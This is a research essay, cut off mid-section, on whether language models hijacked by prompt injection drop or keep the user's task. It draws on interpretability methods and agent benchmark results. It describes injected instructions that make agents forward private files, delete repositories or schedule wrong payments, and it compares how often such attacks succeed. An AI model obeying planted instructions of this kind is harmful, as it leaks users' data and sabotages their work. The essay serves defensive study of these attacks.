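# Do hijacked language models abandon the user's task or keep it alongside the attacker's?

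## What would it mean for a hijacked model to abandon its task?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. Someone plants an instruction in text that the model will process, hoping to make it do something that neither its user nor its developer asked for. For example, a user might ask an email assistant to summarize a supplier's latest message. The message reports that a delivery will be two weeks late, and near its end is a planted instruction to forward contracts.pdf to an outside address. The assistant has one tool for reading mail and another for sending it. If the model calls the sending tool with that file attached, the attacker has hijacked the run.

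In this example, the user task is summarising and the injected task is forwarding. The injection is indirect because the attacker reaches the assistant only through an email that the assistant opens. *CounterSteer* (2026), which proposes a defence, states that such an attacker cannot change the developer's system prompt, the user's message, the tool definitions or the settings that control how the model picks words. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a benchmark for these attacks, adds that the planted instruction does not redefine what the user asked for or authorise anything further. The right outcome is therefore a summary that mentions the late delivery, regardless of what the model does.

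Descriptions of the attack tend to imply that the request for a summary is gone while the model is forwarding the file. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* that a model under a successful attack "abandons its assigned system role". *Reasoning Hijacking* (2026), summarizing earlier definitions, says that injected text "displaces the original instructions in the model's context window". But an ordinary injection removes nothing from the context window, which is the text the model can draw on. The original instructions are still there, a few hundred words above the planted line. "Abandons" is the better word, but a model could abandon a task in several senses, and an experiment that gives evidence about one often doesn't settle the others.

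### One stream of text

Databases once had a similar problem. An attacker typed commands into a form field, and the database executed them. Engineers solved this with parameterised queries, which make the database engine treat whatever the visitor typed as data and never run it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never get such a fix. A model takes in text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). It has no separate channel for commands.

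The email assistant's software joins everything into one sequence: the developer's instructions, the request for a summary, the record of the call that fetched the email, then the email itself with its planted line. Tags mark where each part begins and who supplied it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, point out that the tags also indicate rank. System text outranks the user's, and the model should treat tool output as information rather than instructions. This ranking is called the instruction hierarchy. The tags are also just tokens in the sequence, so developers have to train models to respect them, and nothing in the architecture enforces the ranking if the training falls short.

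In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) use "task drift" to mean a model's departure from the user's request when it obeys embedded text. They count any such obedience as a malfunction, even when the text asks for something harmless, because they judge an instruction by where it came from. A planted line asking for a limerick would be as much of a breach as the one asking for contracts.pdf.

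### How a transformer carries the request forward

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer gives each token a position in the sequence and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each position. The vector starts out as a code for the token alone. A stack of layers then revises it, each layer reading the current vector and adding something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

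$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, Attn is attention, and MLP is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately.

Only attention moves information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads working side by side. At the current position $t$, a head computes a query vector $q_t$; at every position up to and including $t$, it computes a key $k$ and a value $v$. It then compares the query with the keys and turns the matches into weights:

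$$A_{t,t'} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_{t'}/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{s \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}$$

with $d$ the length of the key and query vectors. The head takes the weighted sum of the values, passes it through one more linear map and adds the result to the residual stream at $t$. The weights sum to one, so weight that goes to the email comes off something else. They also never quite reach zero. A request that gets 1% of a head's attention still contributes to what the head writes, if only a little.

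Information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so the software can compute each token's keys and values once, store them, and reuse them as the model writes each new token. The position that matters most in a hijacking is the last one before the model begins its next action. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) calls this position the pre-action token. The last layer's output vector there determines the probabilities that the model will begin a summary or a call to the sending tool.

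### Why abandoning a request is not deleting it

The request for a summary comes before the email in the model's input. The vectors at the request's positions don't depend on anything that comes later, so the planted line cannot change the keys and values stored for the user's words. At the pre-action token and at every token the model writes afterwards, attention heads can match against those keys and retrieve those values, so the request can affect the next word even if it had no effect on the previous one.

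An injection can therefore change only what happens to the request at later positions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) observes that information added to the residual stream persists until some layer removes it. It also reports hints that some neurons and heads do this by reading a component of the vector and writing its negative. So at positions after the planted line, heads might stop fetching the request, or a later layer might erase what they fetched. Either would leave the pre-action vector without the user's task. This is the version of abandonment worth testing. The copy of the task can be missing at one token and present at the next, while the original remains at its earlier position.

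Yu and colleagues found the same persistence with the attacker's text. They took runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which models do everyday office tasks with simulated tools, and edited the internal state of Qwen-2.5-7B at a single position to suppress the injected task. With the edit at layer 24, 25% of attacks still succeeded in the shortest runs and 84.1% in the longest. Extending the edit to the whole tool output lowered the success rate across all runs from 54.2% to 32.3%. Later computation probably drew on the injected text again, since the single-position edit had left it unchanged. Attention to the tool output's wrapper did rise between layers 20 and 24, though Yu and colleagues do not claim to have found the components responsible.

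How much earlier information later computation can use depends on the model's design. In Gemma-4-E4B, according to *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), the last 18 of 42 layers reuse keys and values from earlier layers. These layers can still read the user's request, but only in the form it had by about the middle of the network. From layer 23 on, no later computation reads the vectors at any position except the final one. If a researcher found the user's task in one of those unread vectors, it would have no effect on the model's output. Some agents also run for so long that the surrounding software trims or condenses old text to make room. If the request is lost this way, the model no longer has access to it, but because of the trimming rather than the attack.

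### Four claims about a task

Saying that the model abandoned the summary could mean at least four things: that the text of the request is not in the context, that its content can't be decoded from the model's state when it acts, that it doesn't influence the output, or that the model doesn't write the summary. Anyone can check the first by reading the prompt, and in a standard injection the text of the request is always there.

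Researchers measure decodability with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it runs. In the email case, the probe might use activations from the pre-action token to predict whether the user asked for a summary or a translation. Decoding the request from the request's own tokens would show very little. Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

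A probe's high score needs a baseline for comparison. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews one method, which is to retrain the same probe on scrambled labels to see how much of the original accuracy came from memorising. Yu and colleagues used more controls when testing whether models register a command as an instruction or as data. Their prompts put the same sentence, such as "Calculate 24 plus 76", after either "Execute this request" or "Summarize this note", with and without quotation marks. In the strictest test, they reversed the link between quotation marks and role after training, so that a probe relying on punctuation would fail. The probe's AUROC was 0.924 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 for Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier given only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 0.508, and scrambled labels gave about 0.5.

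Even a well-controlled probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Belinkov considers this the method's main limitation. Researchers train the probe separately, and its success shows that activations correlate with a property, but not that the property plays any part in the model's predictions. Low probe accuracy doesn't show that a model fails to encode a property either, and Barez and colleagues list that inference as an inappropriate use of probes. The information may be there in a form that a simple classifier cannot pick up.

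Influence is a claim about what would happen if something were different. One can test it from outside, by changing the user's request and watching whether the hijacked output changes with it. Testing it inside the model takes an intervention, usually activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure, and for the email it would go like this:

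1. Prepare two prompts that differ only in the planted line, with a harmless sentence of equal length in the clean version.
2. Run the clean prompt and save the model's activations.
3. Run the attacked prompt, but overwrite one activation, say the pre-action vector at layer 20, with its saved counterpart.
4. See whether the model now begins a summary, and repeat for other layers and positions.

Copying a state from the clean run into the attacked run tests whether that state is enough to restore the summary, while copying from the attacked run into the clean run tests whether the clean state was necessary for keeping it. The two tests can give different results. For example, if two heads each carry the request to the pre-action token and either one is enough to keep the summary, corrupting only one changes nothing, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that this head had no role.

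Steering is similar to patching but takes less compute, because it doesn't require a second run when it is applied. The researcher picks a direction $v$, often the average difference between activations in two groups of runs, and replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ as the model runs. A positive $\alpha$ adds more of whatever the direction represents, and a negative $\alpha$ removes some of it.

A task can be decodable at a layer where changing it, at least in the way tested, has little or no effect on the model's behavior. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Yu and colleagues replaced only the component of the pre-action vector along the instruction-or-data direction, using its value from a run that called for a different tool. This never changed the model's choice of tool at layers 8, 12 and 16, but changed it in 82 to 98% of cases at layers 18 to 22. Wen and colleagues studied attacks placed in the user's message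 and found that a probe could tell attacked prompts from benign ones with at least 80% accuracy at every layer of Qwen3-4B, while patches had little effect through layer 18 and their strongest effect at layer 24.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) defines two checks for task completion, both applied to the record of a run, $\tau$. The user task succeeds if $\Phi_{t_u}(\tau) = 1$, and the attack succeeds if $\Phi_{t_{adv}}(\tau) = 1$. The checks are independent, so the assistant can send the user's summary, the attacker's file, both, or neither. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs that pass the attacker's check, and the utility under attack is the share that pass the user's check, although some papers use that name for other quantities. An assistant that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but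 leaves its user without a summary. Wen and colleagues counted a run as resistant when the model refused the attack, so their patches show that the model stops complying with the attacker, but not that it returns to the user's task.

A task can also shape the output without being completed. *CounterSteer* tracks what it calls contamination, where injected text leaks into a legitimate tool call that the attacker wasn't targeting. The user's task could likewise leak into the attacker's tool call. For example, the model might forward contracts.pdf and never answer the user, but say in the covering note that the delivery will be two weeks late. That run fails the user's check, even though the request for a summary seems to have influenced the output.

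### Replacement, coexistence, merging and taking turns

Replacement is the hypothesis that the injected task displaces the user's task from the state that guides the model's next output. If it is right, then in runs where the model is about to forward the file, the state at the pre-action token should be nearly the same whether the user asked for a summary or a translation, provided the email is unchanged.

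Under coexistence, the model still represents both tasks, and both influence its output. It calls the sending tool because that call has more support at that token than the opening of a summary. The summary is still a near alternative, so a small intervention might lead the model to write it instead.

In merging, both tasks are also present, but they don't compete. The model treats the injected task as another request from its user, as if the user had typed "summarise this and forward the file", so it detects no conflict for the instruction hierarchy to settle. Ye and colleagues come closest to defending this view, arguing that models infer who is speaking from how the text sounds.

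The model might also work on the tasks in turn. An agent acts over many steps, and it could forward the file at one step and write the summary at the next. A snapshot taken while it was forwarding the file would make the attacker's task appear to have replaced the user's, even though the model was about to write the summary. Turn-taking only describes when the model works on each task. Both tasks could have been present throughout, or the model could have dropped the user's request and then read it again.

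Few authors defend any of these hypotheses by name. Wen and colleagues write of abandonment, but their experiments compare compliance with refusal and do not test whether the attacker's task replaces the user's or coexists with it. The hypotheses are still useful for sorting results because they predict different outcomes.

| Hypothesis | Behaviour | Attention at the point of action | Probes at the point of action | Interventions |
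|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Only the file goes out; changing the user's request changes nothing in the hijacked output | Little weight on the request | Injected task decodable, user task near chance | Suppressing the injected task leaves no ready alternative until the model reads the request again |
| Coexistence | One task usually wins; small changes in wording tip the balance; the loser leaves traces | Weight on both instructions | Both tasks decodable, perhaps with a signal of conflict | Suppressing the injected task brings the summary back |
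| Merging | Both tasks done, and the reply reports both as finished jobs | Weight on both, as for a two-part request | Both tasks decodable; the planted line registers as user text; no signal of conflict | Making the planted line register as tool output stops the forwarding and spares the summary |
| Turn-taking | Both tasks done, one after the other | Weight shifts between steps | The active task is easier to decode, and which one is active changes | The same edit has different effects at different steps |

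Behaviour only partly separates the rows. A run that completes both tasks fits coexistence, merging and turn-taking. A run that only forwards the file fits replacement, but it fits coexistence equally well if the attacker's task clearly dominates. Attention is even weaker evidence. Barez and colleagues note that attention weights correlate poorly with causal importance. Also, some position between the request and the pre-action token may already hold the request's content, and a head can then fetch it from there without giving much weight to the user's own words.

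Probes are poorly suited to showing that the attacker's task has replaced the user's. If it has, a probe for the user's task should fail, but a failed probe is weak evidence that the task is absent. Stronger evidence would require several kinds of probe to all fail on runs where they succeed without the attack.

Interventions are the most informative of the four, provided researchers account for the information the intervention adds. If a researcher patches the pre-action vector from a clean run into a hijacked one and the model then produces the summary, the patch may have supplied the summary task itself. Replacement and coexistence both predict that result. Steering away from the injected task is a better test when the steering direction comes from hijacked and resisted runs across many different user tasks, because it then carries little information about this particular request. If the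 model still produces the summary, it must be using information from the hijacked run. That information could come from the pre-action vector, as coexistence predicts, or from later layers reading the request again, which replacement allows. Distinguishing these possibilities would require another intervention, such as blocking attention from later positions to the request while steering.

The answer may also depend on the layer. At the pre-action token, the middle layers could represent both tasks while the last few represent only the call to the sending tool. Some narrowing of this kind will happen in any model, attacked or not, because the output at each position is a single token. A hijacked run should therefore be compared with one in which the user openly asked for both the summary and the forwarding. If the summary task is just as hard to decode while the assistant forwards the file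 in that run, a low score in the hijacked run is not evidence that the injection displaced the user's task.

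## Do hijacked models still finish what the user asked for?

Crossing the two completion checks gives four possible outcomes for the email assistant:

| | Forwards the file | Doesn't forward the file |
|---|---|---|
| **Writes the summary** | Both tasks | User task only |
| **Doesn't write the summary** | Injected task only | Neither |

The left column shows the hijacked runs. If the attacker's task replaces the user's for the rest of a run, nearly all of these runs should be in the bottom cell. If the model keeps the user's task or can return to it, many should be in the top cell.

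### Why the usual scores leave this open

Most benchmarks report only the attack success rate (the left column's share of all runs) and the utility under attack (the top row's share). These two rates usually aren't enough to work out what share of hijacked runs finish the user's task. In the invented example below, three models each have 100 attacked runs, an attack success rate of 40% and a utility under attack of 60%.

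| Invented model | Both tasks | Injected task only | User task only | Neither | Hijacked runs that finish the user task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 24 | 16 | 36 | 24 | 60% |
| C | 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 100% |

Models A and C would have identical published scores, even though Model A never completes the user's task when an attack succeeds and Model C always does. When the attack fails, Model C doesn't complete the user's task in two thirds of runs.

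More generally, if $a$ is the attack success rate and $u$ is the utility under attack, the share $s$ of hijacked runs that complete the user task can be anywhere in the range

$$\max\left(0, \frac{a+u-1}{a}\right) \le s \le \min\left(1, \frac{u}{a}\right)$$

With the invented numbers, that range runs from 0 to 1, but it narrows when the rates are extreme. For example, if utility were 95% and the attack success rate 60%, at least 55 of every 60 hijacked runs must have finished the user's task.

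$s$ is easily confused with the reverse share, which is how often the attack succeeded among runs that completed the user's task. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), which tests attacks that reach agents through skills (packages of instructions that an agent can load), reports the reverse share. For model B this would be 24 out of 60, or 40%, whereas $s$ is 24 out of 40, or 60%. The reverse share is useful to someone who has received a good summary and wants to know how likely it is that an attack also succeeded, but it doesn't measure how often hijacked models still finish the user's task.

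### How AgentDojo scores a run

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that appears in many later papers, pairs user tasks with injected tasks. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 949 pairs: 560 in an office suite, 144 in banking, 140 in travel and 105 in Slack. After each run, one fixed program checks whether the agent did the user's task, and another checks whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Readers can therefore fill in the four cells from the run-by-run results, but not from the two headline rates.

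Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, rewrote 40 of AgentDojo's office cases and ran them on GPT-5.6 Luna with several defences. With a small classifier as the defence, the attack success rate was 7.5% and utility was 40%. With PromptArmor, which uses a language model to strip out injected instructions, the rates were 7.5% and 90%. PromptArmor is clearly better for users. But in each case the attacker hijacked three of the 40 runs, and the rates could be the same whether all three of those runs finished the user's task or none did.

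*Learning to Inject* (2026) is one of the papers that use "utility under attack" to mean something else. It scores a pair of user and attacker tasks as 1 if any attack tried on the pair leads the agent to do both, or if no attack works and the agent does the user's task. A high score could therefore come from agents that do both tasks or from agents that were never hijacked.

The design of the attack also matters. Chang and colleagues call an injection task-preserving if the attacker wants the user's task to succeed too, and task-disrupting if the attacker wants it left undone or done wrong. If a user asks an agent to send a report to a supervisor, an injected instruction to send it to the attacker as well is task-preserving, while an instruction to send it only to the attacker is task-disrupting. In AgentDojo, they count injected instructions to abandon the user's task as disrupting and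 all others as preserving. These labels describe the attacker's intent, so an agent may still fail the user's task under a task-preserving injection. Task-preserving injections are better evidence of whether the user's task survives, because an agent that obeys a disrupting injection and leaves the task undone is following the attacker's instructions.

### How often hijacked runs complete both tasks

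The clearest figures come from agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and using a mouse, keyboard and terminal. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, tested three of them on 50 cases each. In every case the agent read a forum thread as part of its job, and one comment in the thread carried an injection. The injected tasks included deleting files, stopping services and sending data out. Programs then inspected the machine to see which tasks the agent had done. An appendix gives the completion rates, from which all four cells follow:

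| Agent | Both tasks | Injected task only | User task only | Neither | Hijacked runs that finish the user task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27 | 3 | 20 | 0 | 90% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 2 | 34 | 0 | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12 | 0 | 37 | 1 | 100% |

Across the three agents, 53 of 58 hijacked runs finished the user's task, compared with 91 of the 92 runs that weren't hijacked. This looks like strong evidence that the attacker's task doesn't permanently replace the user's. The checks cover only the machine's final state, so they can't distinguish an agent that noticed nothing odd from one that noted a risk in its reasoning and acted anyway.

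The shares are also probably too high. Xiong and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if the agent did both tasks, and they retried each case up to ten times until that happened. Runs in which the agent did only the injected task were therefore less likely to end up in the table. The same appendix has results for another attack, StepJack, which they ran once per case. Under StepJack, the agents finished the user's task in 5 of 10 hijacked runs for Opus 4.6, 6 of 9 for Opus 4.8 and 7 of 8 for Gemini, which is two thirds of only 27 runs. The two attacks differ in other ways too, so the retries may not explain the whole gap.

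The shares are even lower in *SkillHarm* (2026), which also studies attacks through skills. Its six agents completed the user's task in an average of 48.1% of successful attacks in one setting and 37.9% in the other. Some of those failures may be unrelated to the attack, since agents often fail at tasks without one. Xiong and colleagues point out that their own figures also lack an attack-free comparison.

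*Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents that operate Android phones and measured how often they still finished the user's task after being hijacked. It counted only tasks that the agent completed when nobody attacked it, and left out attacks meant solely to make the task fail. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished the user's task in 68.1% of the remaining hijacked runs, and in 65.4% when a second model handled the tapping and typing. GUI-Owl, a much smaller model that can run on a phone, finished it in 46.4%.

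So even with a baseline, roughly a third to a half of hijacked runs fail a task that the agent can do. Ordinary variation explains some of this, because an agent that completes a task once may fail it on the next try. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) gives an idea of how much by comparing 9,449 pairs of web-agent runs, one attacked and one not, with the same task and random seed. A judge rated the clean run good and the attacked run bad in 29.1% of pairs, and the reverse in 5.5%. These figures should be about equal if the attacks had no effect, so the attacks clearly do harm, but a noticeable minority of the failures would probably have happened anyway.

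How often hijacked agents finish the user's task also depends on the attack. When Jin and colleagues tried two other automated methods on the same agents, with the injections placed at the same points, the agents finished the task in 38 to 52% of hijacked runs. With two cruder methods, several of the rates were zero, though these come from a handful of runs. These percentages are therefore not fixed properties of a model. Among 2,087 successful injections, Lee and colleagues found some runs that ended at the injected action and others that returned to the user's task.

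### Does the user's goal resist the attack?

If the user's task stays active during an attack, injections that require it to fail should succeed less often than injections that only add an action. Jin and colleagues found that injections requiring the user's task to fail succeeded in 75 to 81% of runs, depending on the agent, while those that leaked data or made an unauthorised change succeeded in 85 to 92%. They suggest that agents are more likely to resist an instruction that contradicts their original goal, and less likely to detect one that only adds to it.

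The difference is suggestive, but it comes from only 28 attacks of the first type and 55 of the second, each run three times per agent. For GUI-Owl, attacks on the user's task were only four points below attacks that leaked data, a gap of about one attack.

The scoring causes more problems. When the injection was ordinary text, Jin and colleagues counted an attack on the user's task as successful if the task failed. But their agents failed 43 to 74% of tasks with no attack at all, so an agent that ignored the injection and then got lost in a menu would count as hijacked. This makes attacks on the user's task look more successful than they are, and the true gap for text injections may be wider than the reported one. The other attacks used fake dialog boxes and counted as successful if the agent tapped "Accept", whatever the attacker's goal, which doesn't show that the agent would have let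 the user's task fail.

*On Task, Off Track* provides a better test of the idea, because many of its injections ask for a wrong version of what the user wanted. In one banking case, the user wants a recurring payment and the injection asks the agent to schedule it for the wrong date. An agent that obeys defeats the user's goal as much as one that gives up. With three attempts per case on AgentDojo, these injections succeeded in 7.5 to 32.4% of cases across seven models, compared with 1.5 to 5.9% for unrelated injected tasks. We would expect them to do badly if having the user's goal made agents resist everything that would defeat it.

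The AgentDojo figure for the wrong versions is based on matching tool calls, while the figure for the unrelated tasks is based on the state of the simulated accounts. This could explain some of the difference. But the same pattern appears in question answering, summarising and similar tasks, where one language model judged both kinds of attack. Success rates there were 9.6 to 51.3% for wrong answers and 0.3 to 15.5% for unrelated requests.

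Taking the two results together, I think the user's task affects which injections work but doesn't stop injections from ruining it. Models seem to reject requests that visibly depart from the task and accept ones that look like part of it, including some that ruin it. A simpler explanation for the second pattern is that a model may read a false detail in a document as information and never weigh it as an instruction. Either way, these rates measure whether a hijacking happens, and we can learn little from them about what remains of the user's task afterward.

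### Labelling each answer with its instruction

The agents so far could do one task and then the other. A model that answers in a single turn has to fit both into one reply, and some do. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness via Referencing*, noticed that in some successful attacks the model introduced the attacker's answer with a phrase like "For the second instruction". They built a defence on this habit. It lets the model answer whatever it likes, provided that it labels each answer:

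1. The software puts the user's instruction on line 1 and splits the document into short lines, each with its own number.
2. The prompt states that the job is to carry out the user's instruction. It asks the model to begin each answer with the line number of the instruction it is following and a copy of that instruction.
3. The software keeps the answer labelled line 1 and deletes the rest.

If someone plants an instruction on line 7 to write a link to a phishing site, the model may well do so. The user never sees the link because it is mislabeled.

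Chen and colleagues tested a defence on 900 questions about passages with planted instructions. Without it, the attacks succeeded 54 to 97% of the time on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With it, no attack succeeded more than 4% of the time. On GPT-4.1, the defence reduced the strongest attack's success rate from 98.3% to 1.2%.

The defence works only if the model doesn't put the label for line 1 on the attacker's answer. The low rates therefore mean that in nearly every attacked reply, the model either ignored the planted instruction or kept its answer separate from the user's. In the printed examples, the model copies out both instructions, answers both and labels each answer correctly, so at least in those replies the attacker's instruction had not replaced the user's.

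The experiment doesn't establish whether the user's answer generally survives a single-turn hijacking, because a reply counts as safe if the attacker's answer is missing from the filtered text. If the model answered only line 7 and labelled it correctly, the filter would delete everything and the defence would count as a success, even though the user got a blank reply. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy only on questions with no attack. On one set of these, all three small models scored about 88%, slightly better than without the defence. Marking the line 1 answers in the attacked replies against the known correct answers would show how often the user still gets a correct answer.

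The prompt is supposed to reveal whether the model has kept the user's task, but it may also help the model keep it. It repeats that the user's instruction is the job and makes the model write that instruction out before answering it, which could bring back a task the model would otherwise have dropped. Also, a line number gives only an instruction's location, so a model that took both instructions for the user's own, as the merging hypothesis proposes, could still number them correctly.

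### What a completed task can establish

Some injections include an instruction to return to the user's task afterwards. An agent that returns may be following that instruction, so the run is weak evidence that the user's request had any independent influence. The run does show that the agent could still tell what the request was, unless the injected text restated it.

A larger problem is that in most of these tests the two tasks barely conflict. Jin and colleagues required that their data leaks and unauthorised changes not interfere with the user's task, and Xiong and colleagues searched for attacks that left it intact. An agent can delete a file and then install the program the user wanted without having to choose between the two tasks. When tasks do conflict, failure can also be hard to interpret. In one case from *On Task, Off Track*, the user wants the agent to star a code repository,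 and the injected instruction is to delete that repository first. After the deletion, the agent can't star the repository even if it still remembers the request.

Results from weak agents are also hard to interpret. GUI-Owl completed only 26.5% of its tasks without an attack, and it had the lowest share of hijacked runs that finished the user's task. Counting only tasks that it had completed once excludes those it can't do, but probably leaves many that it completes only sometimes. Any distraction might make it fail those. The gap between GUI-Owl and the Gemini agents may therefore reflect general fragility rather than a greater tendency to abandon the user's task.

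The way a run ends can also affect whether the user's task counts as failed. An agent typically keeps calling tools until the model writes a closing message. If the email assistant forwards the file and then writes "I have sent the document", the software stops before the model can write the summary. The run is recorded as a failure of the user's task, but the model might have written the summary at once if the user had replied "And the summary?" A follow-up message like this would be easy to add to any of these benchmarks, and it would separate tasks the model could no longer do from tasks it merely left unfinished. Recorded successes can mislead too, because in a long errand the agent may have finished the user's task before it read the planted text, in which case its success is not evidence of what the attack did.

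Even a run without these problems shows only that the model could recover the user's task, because it can reread the request at any step. The high shares from the computer-use agents are evidence against a lasting loss of the user's task, at least when the injected task doesn't prevent the agent from completing it. They don't rule out a loss that lasts for a single action. Detecting such a brief loss would require examining the model's activations while it forwards the file, or changing them and observing what the model does.

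## Can two tasks be present in a model's activations at once?

Models can prepare to do several tasks at the same token, at least when they have learned the tasks from examples. The evidence comes from in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from its prompt without further training. For example, given "France: Paris, Peru: Lima, Egypt:", a capable model writes "Cairo" without an instruction to name capitals.

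### Task vectors

To write "Cairo", the model has to work out from the examples that it should name capitals. In 2023, Hendel and colleagues found a way to capture the result as a single vector. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, use a version of the method that goes roughly like this:

1. Give the model several examples of a task, then a dummy query and the colon after which it would write its answer.
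2. Save the residual stream at that colon, at one of the middle layers. This is the task vector.
3. Give the model a different query, with no examples and no instructions.
4. Overwrite the vector at the new prompt's last colon, at the same layer, with the saved one.

If the model now names the right capital, the saved vector was enough to specify the task. The vector can't simply contain the answer, because it came from a prompt with a different query.

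The method doesn't work well on every task. Li, Campbell and colleagues tested it on 14 simple tasks with three sizes of Google's Gemma V3 model. On two counting tasks, the vector recovered less than half of the accuracy the models reached with 32 examples in the prompt. Those tasks may depend on information the models spread over more of the context.

### Several tasks at one token

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, mixed examples of several tasks in one prompt. In one case, the examples were all sums of two-digit numbers, with answers written in digits or in English, French or Spanish words. The prompt contained 20 examples of each kind in random order, followed by the query "91 + 83", with no indication of which kind of answer was wanted. Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 52%, 13%, 11% and 22%, leaving about 2% for everything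 else.

They call this task superposition. They tested three large models on four sets of tasks, and in every set each model gave a noticeable probability to the answers of at least two tasks. The split was often uneven, even though each task had the same number of examples. GPT-3.5 gave much more probability to a country's capital than to its continent, and all three models gave almost no probability to the last letter of a word when the alternative was the first letter.

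Xiong, Cai and colleagues suggest thinking of the output as a weighted sum over tasks:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) \approx \sum_{\text{task}} P(\text{output} \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt})\, P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})$$

The last factor is the probability the model assigns to each task, given the prompt. The paper describes the formula as an over-simplification, and the formula does not specify how a model would compute such a sum.

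Researchers extracted task vectors from Llama-3 8B for prompts that mixed examples of different tasks. When half the examples were translations into French and half into German, the vector lay roughly on the line between the vectors for French alone and German alone. With three tasks in equal shares, it lay near the middle of the triangle formed by the three single-task vectors. However, they plotted only two axes, chosen to separate the tasks, so the mixed vectors could differ from a simple blend along other axes.

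They also made blends by hand. With $V_1$ and $V_2$ as the vectors for two tasks, they patched

$$V_\lambda = \lambda V_1 + (1-\lambda) V_2$$

into a prompt that had no examples, and varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. The model then gave probability to both tasks' answers, with the balance depending on $\lambda$. This is fairly direct evidence that one vector at one position can specify two tasks. But the blends also put more probability on irrelevant answers than real mixed prompts did, so blending probably isn't the whole mechanism.

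Models don't seem to need special training to do two tasks at once. Xiong, Cai and colleagues trained a small model on prompts that each contained examples of only one task, such as copying the second of eight characters. When they gave it a prompt that mixed examples of two such tasks evenly, it split its probability about evenly between the two answers. They also proved that a seven-layer transformer with $K$ heads per layer can do $K$ tasks in superposition, although the proof doesn't show that training would find such a network.

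### After the first word

Superposition usually doesn't last long in the output. Xiong, Cai and colleagues report "generation collapse", in which the model tends to continue with a single task once it has produced one token. For example, once the model has answered 91 + 83 with "ciento", only the Spanish answer fits. That token is now part of the context and makes the other three tasks much less likely.

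The email assistant from the earlier sections would be in a similar position. Before it acts, it might give substantial probability both to starting the summary and to calling the sending tool. Once it starts writing the tool call, almost every sensible continuation belongs to the attacker's task. From then on, the output would look as if the attacker's task had completely replaced the user's, whether or not the activations still represented both.

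A model's activations may still represent more than one task when its output follows only one. Li, Campbell and colleagues trained simple decoders to identify which of 14 tasks a prompt was about from a token's activations, and these worked at positions throughout the context. But vectors that could make a model do the task in a new prompt appeared only at certain tokens, mainly the colon just before an answer. The researchers describe the decodable information as inert, and the vectors as a representation that the model forms just in time.

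They also found that a task vector can guide an answer several tokens long, but that its influence fades when the answer has independent parts, such as the antonyms of three different words. If agents work the same way, the user's task could be inactive while the model writes the attacker's tool call and become active again at the next step. That would fit the turn-taking hypothesis and explain how a model can finish the user's task after a hijacking. But nobody has shown that this happens in hijacked agents, and the tasks in these experiments were far simpler than an agent's.

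### Instructions are not examples

The superposition results don't directly apply to prompt injection. A prompt with mixed examples is ambiguous, so a model that spreads its probability over several answers may be uncertain which task the examples demonstrate. The email assistant's prompt states both tasks explicitly, and the model has to determine whether to follow one or both.

Models also seem to process the two kinds of prompt in partly different ways. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared them using function vectors, which are like task vectors but come from attention heads. To build a function vector, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task, inserted that average into prompts that didn't specify the task, and measured how much the probability of the right answer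 rose. They then added together the average outputs of the 20 heads with the largest effect.

One study compared a vector built from examples of a task with one built from written instructions for the same task. Only 7 of the top 20 attention heads were the same for both vectors in the two Llama-3.2-3B models, and only 4 in the Llama-3.1-8B models. In the best models, adding an instruction vector raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50%. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) likewise found vectors for instructions about an answer's format, length and wording.

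Davidson and colleagues then added both vectors at the same layer, which worked better than either vector alone in nearly every model. This shows that two sources of task information can share the residual stream without interfering with each other. But both vectors specified the same task, so there was no conflict between tasks. For some models, adding one vector twice helped about as much, which suggests that part of the gain came from a stronger signal rather than extra information.

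A model could plausibly represent two rival instructions at once, but we have to examine runs where it was attacked to find out whether it does.

### How TaskTracker measures drift

Abdelnabi and colleagues looked at the activations of attacked models in 2024, with a tool called TaskTracker. It compares the model's state before and after it reads the outside text:

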